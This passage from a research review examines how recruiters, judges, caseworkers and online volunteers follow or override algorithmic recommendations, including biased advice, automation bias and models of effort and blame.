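Participants changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, though whether the scores were biased explained only about 1.6% of the variation in the size of the changes. Across the whole sample, participants tended to lower the German applicants' scores and raise the Turkish applicants'. Individuals varied widely, and some did the opposite.

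At the end, the researchers asked whether the algorithm's decisions had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had seen the biased version, 54 said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen the unbiased version. This suggests that some of the 54 were guessing or giving the answer they thought they should. The people who reported the bias considered the program less fair, less objective and less accurate than the others did. They also had a lower opinion of algorithms in general and were more often dissatisfied with the finalists.

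But the people who noticed the bias had not corrected the scores any more than the people who missed it. The paper's abstract states that relying less on the algorithm led more people to notice the bias, but the results show only that it led to more dissatisfaction with the finalists. Participants could presumably even out the scores of two similar applicants without noticing that the lower score usually belonged to a Turkish man. Others may have seen the pattern only when the final question pointed it out, too late to change anything.

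To test for selective adherence, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach checked whether people with worse attitudes towards Turkish people left more of the scores unchanged. They used three measures of attitude for each of two jobs, and one of the six correlations was significant. People with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made larger changes in the manager round (absolute correlation 0.16, *p* = .012). Six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

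The measure also fits the hypothesis poorly. It added up changes in either direction to all eight applicants' scores, so a participant who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores even further would count as relying less on the algorithm. The reported *p*-value matches a sample of all 260 people, half of whom had seen no biased scores. The researchers conclude that they found selective adherence, but the evidence for it is weak. Because no version of the program favoured Turkish applicants, the experiment also could not compare advice that fits the stereotype with advice that contradicts it.

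### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Research on criminal courts offers a better-controlled test. American judges often see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, gave a similar task to 554 online workers. Each worker read profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated each defendant's chance of being arrested again or missing a court date if released. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. One group also saw a risk score from a statistical model that did not use race.

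Because the other group made its estimates without the score, the researchers had an unaided baseline for every defendant. They defined the score's influence as:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

This measure of influence resembles the weight on advice, but it compares two groups of people instead of one person's first and final guesses. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means their estimates matched it on average. The overall average influence was 0.61.

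When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, its influence was almost the same for Black defendants (0.61) and white defendants (0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (*p* = .02). So if people's unaided estimate of a defendant's risk was 30% and the score was 40%, they would end up at about 37% for a Black defendant and 35% for a white one. Green and Chen called such differences "disparate interactions".

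*Disparate Interactions* supports only half of what selective adherence predicts. People were readier to accept unfavourable predictions about Black defendants than about white ones, but no readier to accept favourable predictions about white defendants than about Black ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise this experiment and a companion study as showing both effects, which overstates the support *Disparate Interactions* gives their hypothesis.

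Green and Chen also found that participants went above the score in 30.0% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers controlled for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions, and the Black defendants had longer records on average. The model had already counted those records, so participants were in effect counting them twice. A similar thing could happen in hiring if a program marked down an applicant for a career gap and the recruiter then did the same. If gaps were more common in one group, that group would lose out even if the recruiter had no stereotype about it.

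When the score was higher than people's own estimates, race still predicted how much the score influenced them after the researchers allowed for criminal records. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people use an algorithm's advice differently depending on a person's group. The participants were not judges, though. They were also bad at recognising unfairness, as their ratings of the model's fairness were unrelated to how much more often it had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk in the cases they saw.

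### Judges in Kentucky

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in pretrial decisions since 2011. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, a 2018 study of court records by Megan Stevenson found that judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for Black defendants. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study that similarly found judges more often overrode moderate scores to set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and a warning sign for Black ones.

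The judges were deciding real cases, so the pattern is harder to dismiss than a result from an online survey. It is less clear that stereotypes caused the pattern, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways a judge can see, such as the details of the alleged offence.

The disparity may also predate the scores. Green and Chen report that the study of Kentucky's 2011 reform found no effect on racial disparities. Suppose that judges already demanded money from Black defendants more often than from white defendants with similar records. If they continued to do so, the gap would stay the same, but each of those decisions would now count as an override of a lenient score. The data would then show selective overrides even though the scores had not changed the judges' decisions.

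RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also reports that, among other judges, racial disparities in detention shrink as judges follow the risk tool more often. This is consistent with selective overrides contributing to the disparities. But the judges who followed the tool most also released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, so their disparities could be smaller simply because they detained so few people.

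Judges do not always override recommendations in the direction that a negative stereotype would suggest. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites work by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. A stereotype of young people as dangerous would have led them to do the opposite. They may have thought that young people deserve another chance, which is a view about punishment rather than risk.

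### How big is the stereotype effect?

Green and Chen's results allow the most direct comparison between the influence of advice and that of a stereotype. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it reduced them by an average of 14 percentage points for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, it raised them by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This 1.2-point difference was about a sixth of the increase for Black defendants. Measured in points, it was not statistically significant (*p* = .08) when the researchers averaged the estimates for each defendant.

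Advice can substantially affect professionals' decisions too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened after Kentucky began recommending, in June 2011, that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Most judges had already been using the scores, so Albright could isolate the effect of adding a recommendation. It increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient because some of the blame would fall on the recommendation if the defendant went on to offend.

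In the Washington experiment, severely biased advice moved choices by 28 to 43 points from the unaided baseline, but it is unclear from the data whether stereotype-consistent advice moved them further. The Dutch experiments are the exception, because the surname made a difference of 3.7 points in one direction and 3.3 in the other, at least as much as the two or three points that a low score seems to have added. This is mainly because participants paid so little attention to the score.

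Where advice strongly influences people, only a small part of that influence appears to depend on a stereotype. The evidence for any stereotype effect is weak. Across the Dutch citizens and civil servants combined, participants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 7.8% of the time and the Dutch teacher 8.4% of the time. The two groups differ too much for these averages to describe either one, but they show how little the experiments support a general tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

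These results don't rule out a small effect. The Washington experiment could have missed a difference of seven or eight points, so it doesn't contradict a gap of 3.7. An experiment would need about 1,070 people per surname to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the dismissal rates in study 2, which had about 400 per surname.

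## Do recruiters and other professionals defer as much as volunteers?

Professionals have generally followed algorithmic advice less closely than the Washington volunteers, who sided with severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The advice still influenced professionals' choices. Hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose the better-graded applicant only slightly more often than chance, yet a biased program reversed which gender they favoured. In France, wrong advice from an algorithm led more than half of a group of recruiters to prefer the weaker of two candidates. None of the experiments gave professionals and volunteers the same task, so differences in the tasks may explain the lower adherence as much as differences between the groups.

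### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 professionals chose between pairs of applicants. Half worked in human resources (HR) and chose whom to hire, and the other half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to.

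The applicants were real people. Earlier in 2023, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, then played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. An HR professional earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and a banker earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

The researchers trained programs on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality. Both generic programs strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

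Each professional first said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, then judged 12 pairs of applicants. They were randomly assigned to work with no AI (460 people), a fair program (474) or a generic one (477). The programs gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic contributed to it. Participants knew they could ignore the grades, according to *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report on the experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). Most pairs differed in gender or nationality, and the two applicants were never more than two grades apart.

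Even when one applicant was two grades ahead, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Severe advice moved the Washington volunteers' choices much further from 50%.

Participants followed the fair programs no more than the generic ones, whose grades were biased. This is surprising because the researchers had told participants which kind they were using, and had warned users of the generic programs that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

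Always choosing the applicant with the higher grade would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. People with AI followed the grades so little that they earned no more than people without it. Gaudeul and colleagues reasonably call this algorithm aversion. The size of the missed reward is less certain, because the programs had learned from the same 528 applicants the professionals judged and so probably predicted their results better than they would have predicted those of new applicants.

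In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring program was more accurate than the fair one, at 91% against 85%. Its advice was discriminatory, but not mistaken in the way that a false fire warning in a cockpit is. A professional who overrode it to treat men and women equally may have been giving up money for fairness. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to biased advice more than whether they notice errors.

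Several features of the task may have helped participants judge independently. They had just described their own preferences, which the researchers then showed them in a table. They also had only six facts about each applicant, which made it easy to form a view without help. The Washington volunteers, by contrast, had to choose between nearly tied candidates in a hurry.

### How weak adherence reversed a gender preference

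Participants without AI tended to choose women, although 51% had stated a preference for men. With a fair program, this tendency disappeared, and with a generic program, participants favoured men. The programs' grades affected choices even after the researchers allowed for the applicants' characteristics, so participants were not simply picking the same people as the program for their own reasons.

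The results for nationality were less encouraging. Unaided participants favoured Germans overall, though Italians tended to prefer Italians. The generic programs led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair ones did not reduce the bias.

A program that people mostly ignore can reverse their preference if the preference is weak and the program's recommendations always favour the same group. Suppose a recruiter working alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman. If a program changes five of those choices to the man, the recruiter will choose the woman 47 times. The program would have turned a small advantage for women into a small disadvantage, but an employer who looked only at the low adherence rate might think it had little effect.

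This also explains why frequent overrides did not protect applicants. To cancel a program's bias, reviewers have to reject its biased recommendations more often than its other ones. Participants rejected a lot of advice, but they rejected it about as often when the program was fair as when it was discriminatory. Overrides like these reduce the bias but do not remove it.

### Did personal preferences drive the overrides?

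Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by the same amount whether they had a fair program, a generic program or none. Yet the researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair programs to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic programs more often when the recommendations matched their own preferences, which sounds like selective adherence.

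The two findings are compatible if preferences and advice simply add together:

chance of choosing the man = starting point + effect of preference + effect of advice

Without advice, one recruiter might choose the man 60% of the time and another 40%. If a program that favours men raises these figures to 65% and 45%, it has influenced both recruiters equally. The first agrees with the program much more often than the second, who appears to be resisting it, but the 20-point gap between them existed before the advice.

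Selective adherence would also require advice to have a larger effect on people who already agree with it. For example, if the program moved the first recruiter by eight points and the second by two, the gap between them would widen from 20 points to 26. In the experiment, preferences would then have mattered more with a generic program than with no AI. They did not, so the results count against selective adherence. Participants' choices alone also cannot show that they overrode advice in order to favour their preferred applicants. They may have judged applicants much as they would have without the program and given its grade a little weight.

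The researchers had also worried that a prejudiced recruiter might use a fair program's grade as a reliable guide to merit, then adjust it precisely to suit their prejudice. This would make preferences more influential when a fair program was available, but the experiment found no sign of it. Fair programs did not weaken people's preferences either, so a recruiter who favours one group will probably keep doing so after the employer installs a fair program.

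### What the professionals said about overriding AI

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants and asked them to think aloud while repeating part of the task. Most liked the idea of using AI at work, especially for analysing data. They were less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge qualities such as performance in an interview. They thought they were better than a program at weighing individual circumstances.

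The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they never learned whether the AI's decisions or their own had turned out well. Without that feedback, recruiters cannot tell whether they are overriding too often or too rarely.

Gaudeul and colleagues infer from these conversations that reviewers follow discriminatory AI recommendations when doing so serves their organisation's norms and objectives. The inference is plausible, but it rests on 13 volunteers' descriptions of their work. The experiment did not vary what an employer wanted, so it cannot confirm it.

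EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion well, because people with a generic program still favoured men even though they were warned and often overrode its recommendations.

### Better advice, less checking

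People may defer to a program because checking its recommendations takes effort, and they have less reason to check a more accurate program. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua started from a simple mathematical model and tested this idea on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough. They can rely on the program's signal, or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth, where a correct decision is worth 1. If *P* is the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, the recruiter checks only when the signal leaves enough doubt:

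*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

The signal *s* lies between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes the program's precision. If half of all candidates are good, then:

*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

If the program gives a candidate a signal of 0.8, the candidate has an 80% chance of being good when the program's precision, *a*, is 2, and about a 98% chance when *a* is 4. A recruiter with a checking cost of 0.1 will check in the first case and accept the program's recommendation in the second. The recruiter makes no mistakes if the program is useless, because they check everyone, or if it is perfect, even though they check nobody. Between those extremes, some errors get through, so a more precise program can lead to worse decisions.

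Dell'Acqua then hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience in HR, at an average of about $40 an hour. The recruiters believed they were screening applicants for a consultancy's client. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, for a total of 7,964 evaluations, and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

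One group of recruiters worked alone. The other three groups each had a program that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and were told roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, learning after each one whether they had been right, then judged 32 more without feedback. The table gives estimates for those 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

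| Program | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 53.1% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.9% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% program spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% program, a clear difference that fits the theory. But compared with having no program, the 75% program increased the time recruiters spent, while the 85% program did not significantly reduce it. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, another measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two programs.

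The evidence is weaker for Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that recruiters made better decisions with the worse program. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = .52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the difference was about 0.2 points and of borderline statistical significance (*p* = .06).

The recruiters also lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. Those with the 85% program would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters with the perfect program knew that it had been correct in more than 99% of cases, yet they overrode it 15% of the time and were wrong whenever they did. "Falling asleep at the wheel" therefore describes only part of the recruiters' behaviour. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes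 that checking always reveals the truth, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The 53% figure may not be exact. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 63% of candidates. For agreement to fall to 53%, the recruiters would have had to reject roughly 95% of the program's wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe given their accuracy. The figure is still good evidence that they followed the weaker program less than the better ones.

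### Wrong advice about unequal candidates

Employers rely on reviewers to catch recommendations that contradict the candidates' records. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) was a more direct test than the Washington experiment of whether they do. In the study, 694 French professionals who take part in recruitment received a job description for an HR manager and two résumés. One candidate matched the description, and the other had less suitable experience, education, language and management skills.

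Some participants received no advice. Others saw a recommendation for either the suitable or the unsuitable candidate, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm made by a fictional company. Participants then rated and ranked the candidates.

The professionals trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, but wrong advice from the algorithm influenced them more. Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the unsuitable candidate first. The share was 40% with wrong advice from the human expert and 55.4% with wrong advice from the algorithm. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had predicted that the human expert would have more influence.

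If an employer had asked these professionals which adviser they trusted, the answers would have pointed to the wrong source of risk.

Correct advice had much less effect than wrong advice. Recommending the suitable candidate did not significantly widen the gap between the two candidates' ratings, whether the recommendation came from the expert or the algorithm. A wrong recommendation from this algorithm would therefore have hurt an employer more than a correct one helped, and the overall effect would depend on how often it was wrong.

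The result looks like automation bias, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are careful about calling it that. More than a third of the professionals preferred the unsuitable candidate without any prompting, so the difference between the résumés was less obvious than the researchers had intended. Some participants may also have assumed that the algorithm had detected something they had missed, which would be a reasoned use of advice even though it led them to the wrong candidate. Still, the 20-point increase is the best evidence here that an algorithm can lead hiring professionals into an error they could have avoided by reading the file.

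### Scores for college applicants

The experiments so far used invented vacancies or tests. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real decisions by admissions officers at a selective American university. The officers reviewed 19,545 applications in 2022, each with a score from 1 to 10 based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission.

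Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average gap of about two points. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, so some applicants were shown with their higher score and others with their lower one. Neither model was known to be worse.

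Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = .21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. One model gave somewhat higher scores to applicants from underrepresented minorities and to those who would be the first in their family to attend college, but this led to no detectable differences in admission.

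Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Because so few applicants were admitted, a one-point effect would still have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but it does not rule out an influence that could matter to applicants near the borderline.

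The comparison also does not show what would have happened without a score, because both groups saw one. Any effect the scores had on both groups, such as changing the order in which officers read applications, would not appear in it. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but ignored differences of a point or two.

The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and never rejected or advanced anyone because of it. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the models had not used the letters. The Washington volunteers had much less information besides the AI's recommendation.

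Lee and colleagues point to other field research in which professionals limited an algorithm's effects. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and child-welfare call screeners reduced it to 9%. Discretion does not always help minorities, as bail decisions in Kentucky show, but these results make it hard to treat 90% adherence as typical of professionals.

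### Recruiters who feel in control

AI can shape hiring decisions in ways other than making recommendations. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI such as ChatGPT. Nearly all felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One called herself "the deciding factor", and another said his team did not use AI for any real hiring decisions.

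That confidence was hard to reconcile with how they described their work. They used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, then to summarise the résumés and interviews they judged against those guides. One recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who seldom looked at the full transcripts. Another said she did not need to double-check which applicants her AI filter had removed. A third could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had given the agent its instructions.

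Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it can set the terms of a decision before anyone consciously makes one. A senior recruiter said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that the seventh item did not belong. The interviewers never asked about it, but it affected how they ranked candidates. Nobody on the team had followed a recommendation in the usual sense, so the adherence rate would not have measured the AI's influence. It would also miss the influence of a filter if recruiters never look at the applicants who were screened out, because they then have no chance to override a rejection. When the filter removes someone suitable, this kind of reliance is an error of omission.

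The interviews cannot show how often this happens or whether it changed who got a job. Surati and colleagues sought out people who used generative AI, and only 19 of the 560 they contacted on LinkedIn took part. The recruiters also described their own work from memory, and three withheld some details because of company policy. Even so, their accounts bring to mind the Washington volunteers who called the advice unimportant but sometimes followed it closely.

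### Does experience protect against deference?

Experience does not reliably protect recruiters from bad advice, though it seemed to help in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Recruiters who reported considerable HR experience gained 3.1 percentage points in accuracy from the program that was 75% accurate, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the program was often wrong.

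The same independence made experienced recruiters less accurate when the program was perfect. They made the right decision about 84% of the time, against 87% for less experienced ones. Recruiters who had used AI advice before were right 81% of the time, against 86% for those who hadn't. These groups were small, with only about 12 of the less experienced recruiters in each condition, so the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they suggest that experience makes people override recommendations more often. There is less evidence that it makes people better at choosing which ones to override, which is what an employer would want.

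Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux measured expertise by combining years spent recruiting with the number of applications someone usually screened. People with more expertise were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 1.44 for each step up in expertise. They report a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.80, but appear to have calculated it on the wrong scale. Their other figures imply an interval of about 1.0 to 2.1 and a *p*-value of about .05, so the evidence that expertise made people more vulnerable is borderline. There is no sign that it protected them.

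Confidence did little to protect participants from wrong advice either. Those who rated their own judgement above the algorithm's were more likely to have followed its wrong advice. Those who trusted their own evaluation of the candidates were somewhat less likely to have done so, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants answered these questions after seeing the advice, so some may have felt confident because the algorithm had agreed with them.

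Recruiters may also find it harder to gain experience once AI does much of their work. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed had become reluctant to read résumés or research a job themselves, and the problem seemed worse among junior staff. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Interviews at a single point in time can't show that anyone's skills declined, but these suggest that years in the job may become a less reliable sign that a reviewer can judge candidates without help.

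### What is missing from live hiring

AI can change which candidates recruiters choose for real jobs. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. An AI system interviewed 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs and rated their skills. Some recruiters saw its reports, while others had only the résumés and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed every shortlisted applicant without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports.

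Recruiters with the reports shortlisted people who had weaker résumé scores but stronger AI-rated skills. Of the candidates they chose, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without the reports. The recruiters seem to have benefited from relying on the AI, even though they seldom opened the recordings and transcripts they could have used to check its ratings. An independent expert agreed with 96% of the ratings in a sample of 60 interviews, so there may have been few serious errors to catch. The experiment shows that recruiters respond to useful information from AI, but it doesn't show what they do when the information is wrong.

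None of these studies observed recruiters in live hiring while randomly varying whether the advice was correct or which group it favoured. Records from ordinary recruitment are not an easy substitute for such an experiment. At the Danish job portal in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), for example, recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the recommendations, so jobs with and without AI advice may differ in other ways.

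Giving recruiters deliberately biased advice about real applicants would harm some of those applicants. The method Lee and colleagues used in college admissions could avoid much of this problem. An employer could take two equally accurate programs that rank the same applicants differently, and randomly assign each recruiter to see one of the rankings. If one program tended to rank women higher than the other, the employer could compare the recruiters' shortlists to see how much of that difference carried over into their choices.

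## Why do people follow advice in some tasks and overrule it in others?

People tend to follow advice when they have little other information, and to overrule it when they have good evidence against it. This explains much of the gap between the Washington volunteers, who followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, and the Dutch citizens, about 11% of whom dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. It does not explain why hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany largely ignored a program's grades even though they knew only six facts about each applicant.

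Researchers have four main explanations for why people defer to AI advice. People may be saving effort, treating the advice as useful information, protecting themselves from blame, or feeling less responsible because a machine is involved. Several of these can affect the same decision, but they have different implications for an employer. A bonus for accuracy might motivate a recruiter who is trying to save effort but would do little for one who fears blame.

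### Saving effort and attention

Accepting a recommendation takes far less effort than reading a résumé. In an influential 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do at once pay less attention to whatever a machine is already checking. If this is right, people should defer more when overriding a recommendation takes more work or when they are short of time.

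Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when overriding takes more work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They scored each person on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

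As predicted, people who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' other characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to override any suggestion, but it didn't make them less accurate overall in this task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias and mentions the missed errors, but not that overall accuracy was no lower.

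Other results suggest that effort was only part of the problem. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of miscopied figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, a recruiter who doesn't understand what a job requires could read every line of a résumé and still miss a bad recommendation.

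About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate. This is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. People treated later suggestions the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong, although anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious.

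The evidence on time pressure is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, cite an experiment in which people relied more on an algorithm when they had to decide quickly. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned correct judgements after AI advice at the same rate with and without time pressure. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to cross a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. With only 38 harmful changes, the study could easily have missed a modest difference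 in their rate.

Saving effort can be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers decide how much to delegate and check based on the effort it takes them, while their employer cares about the results. Some of these workers check less than the employer would want, even though they have no psychological biases in the model. Workers who differ only slightly in how well they can verify the AI's work can also behave very differently. So recruiters who put in less effort with a more accurate program, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, may be making a reasonable decision about their own time.

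### Sensible use of informative advice

Someone who uses advice sensibly combines it with what they already know. Suppose that a program is right a fraction *q* of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to the recruiter's. The recruiter should then add the two sources of evidence together:

log-odds that the advice is right = recruiter's own evidence + log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))

Advice from a program that is right 75% of the time is worth 1.1 on this scale, and advice from one that is right 90% of the time is worth 2.2. If the recruiter's reading of the résumés counts against the advice by 1.5, they should overrule the first program and follow the second. When the candidates are tied, the recruiter's own evidence is worth zero, so it makes sense to follow any program that is right more than half the time.

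People who use advice sensibly should override it more often when it is wrong, provided they know something the program doesn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to test this on real decisions because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline began giving each family a risk score from 1 to 20, which workers used to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, often as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

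The program flagged the highest-risk families for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They investigated 66% of all flagged families but only 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited these families offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and about 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers' judgement was sound.

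These were trained staff making serious decisions, so the results are good evidence that professionals can resist wrong advice. The workers could do this without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records, so they may have given their own evidence its usual weight. They still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake, and below the highest scores there was little sign that they corrected scores that were too high. They did not ignore the program either. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of families who met the criteria for a flag, up from 58%.

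De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Recruiters may have neither advantage if they joined after the software arrived and see only its summaries.

College advisers also seem to use information that an algorithm lacks. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who received automated alerts about students at risk of dropping out. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on other information, such as a student's money problems or career plans. Their statistical test can identify interventions that might reflect expertise but cannot prove that they did.

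Advice is most useful when it adds to what a person already knows. In a paid hiring game described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), participants had each applicant's role and the program had their personality type, but neither had both. Participants made better decisions when the recommendations were designed to complement their information than when the program recommended its own best prediction. With the complementary recommendations, they also did better than either people or the program alone.

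But people are often poor at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode right AI advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. The paper's figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could partly tell the two apart, but they made the right decision only about 64% of the time and would have done better by always following the AI. More detailed displays made them follow the advice more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

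Difficult questions can make it harder for people to reject wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but didn't help them meaningfully when it was wrong. In those cases, people who saw its answers adopted a wrong one more than half the time.

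### Protection from blame

A recruiter can follow a recommendation they doubt because a mistake would be harder to defend if they had ignored the program. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this idea mathematically, assuming that an error is worse for the decision-maker when they went against the advice than when they followed it.

In a hiring version, let *a* be the cost of rejecting a good candidate and *b* the cost of hiring a bad one. A recruiter who cares only about these costs should hire when the chance that the candidate is bad is no higher than:

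*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Now suppose the program recommends rejection, and hiring a bad candidate against its advice would bring an extra personal cost, *d*. The highest risk the recruiter will accept falls to:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *d*)

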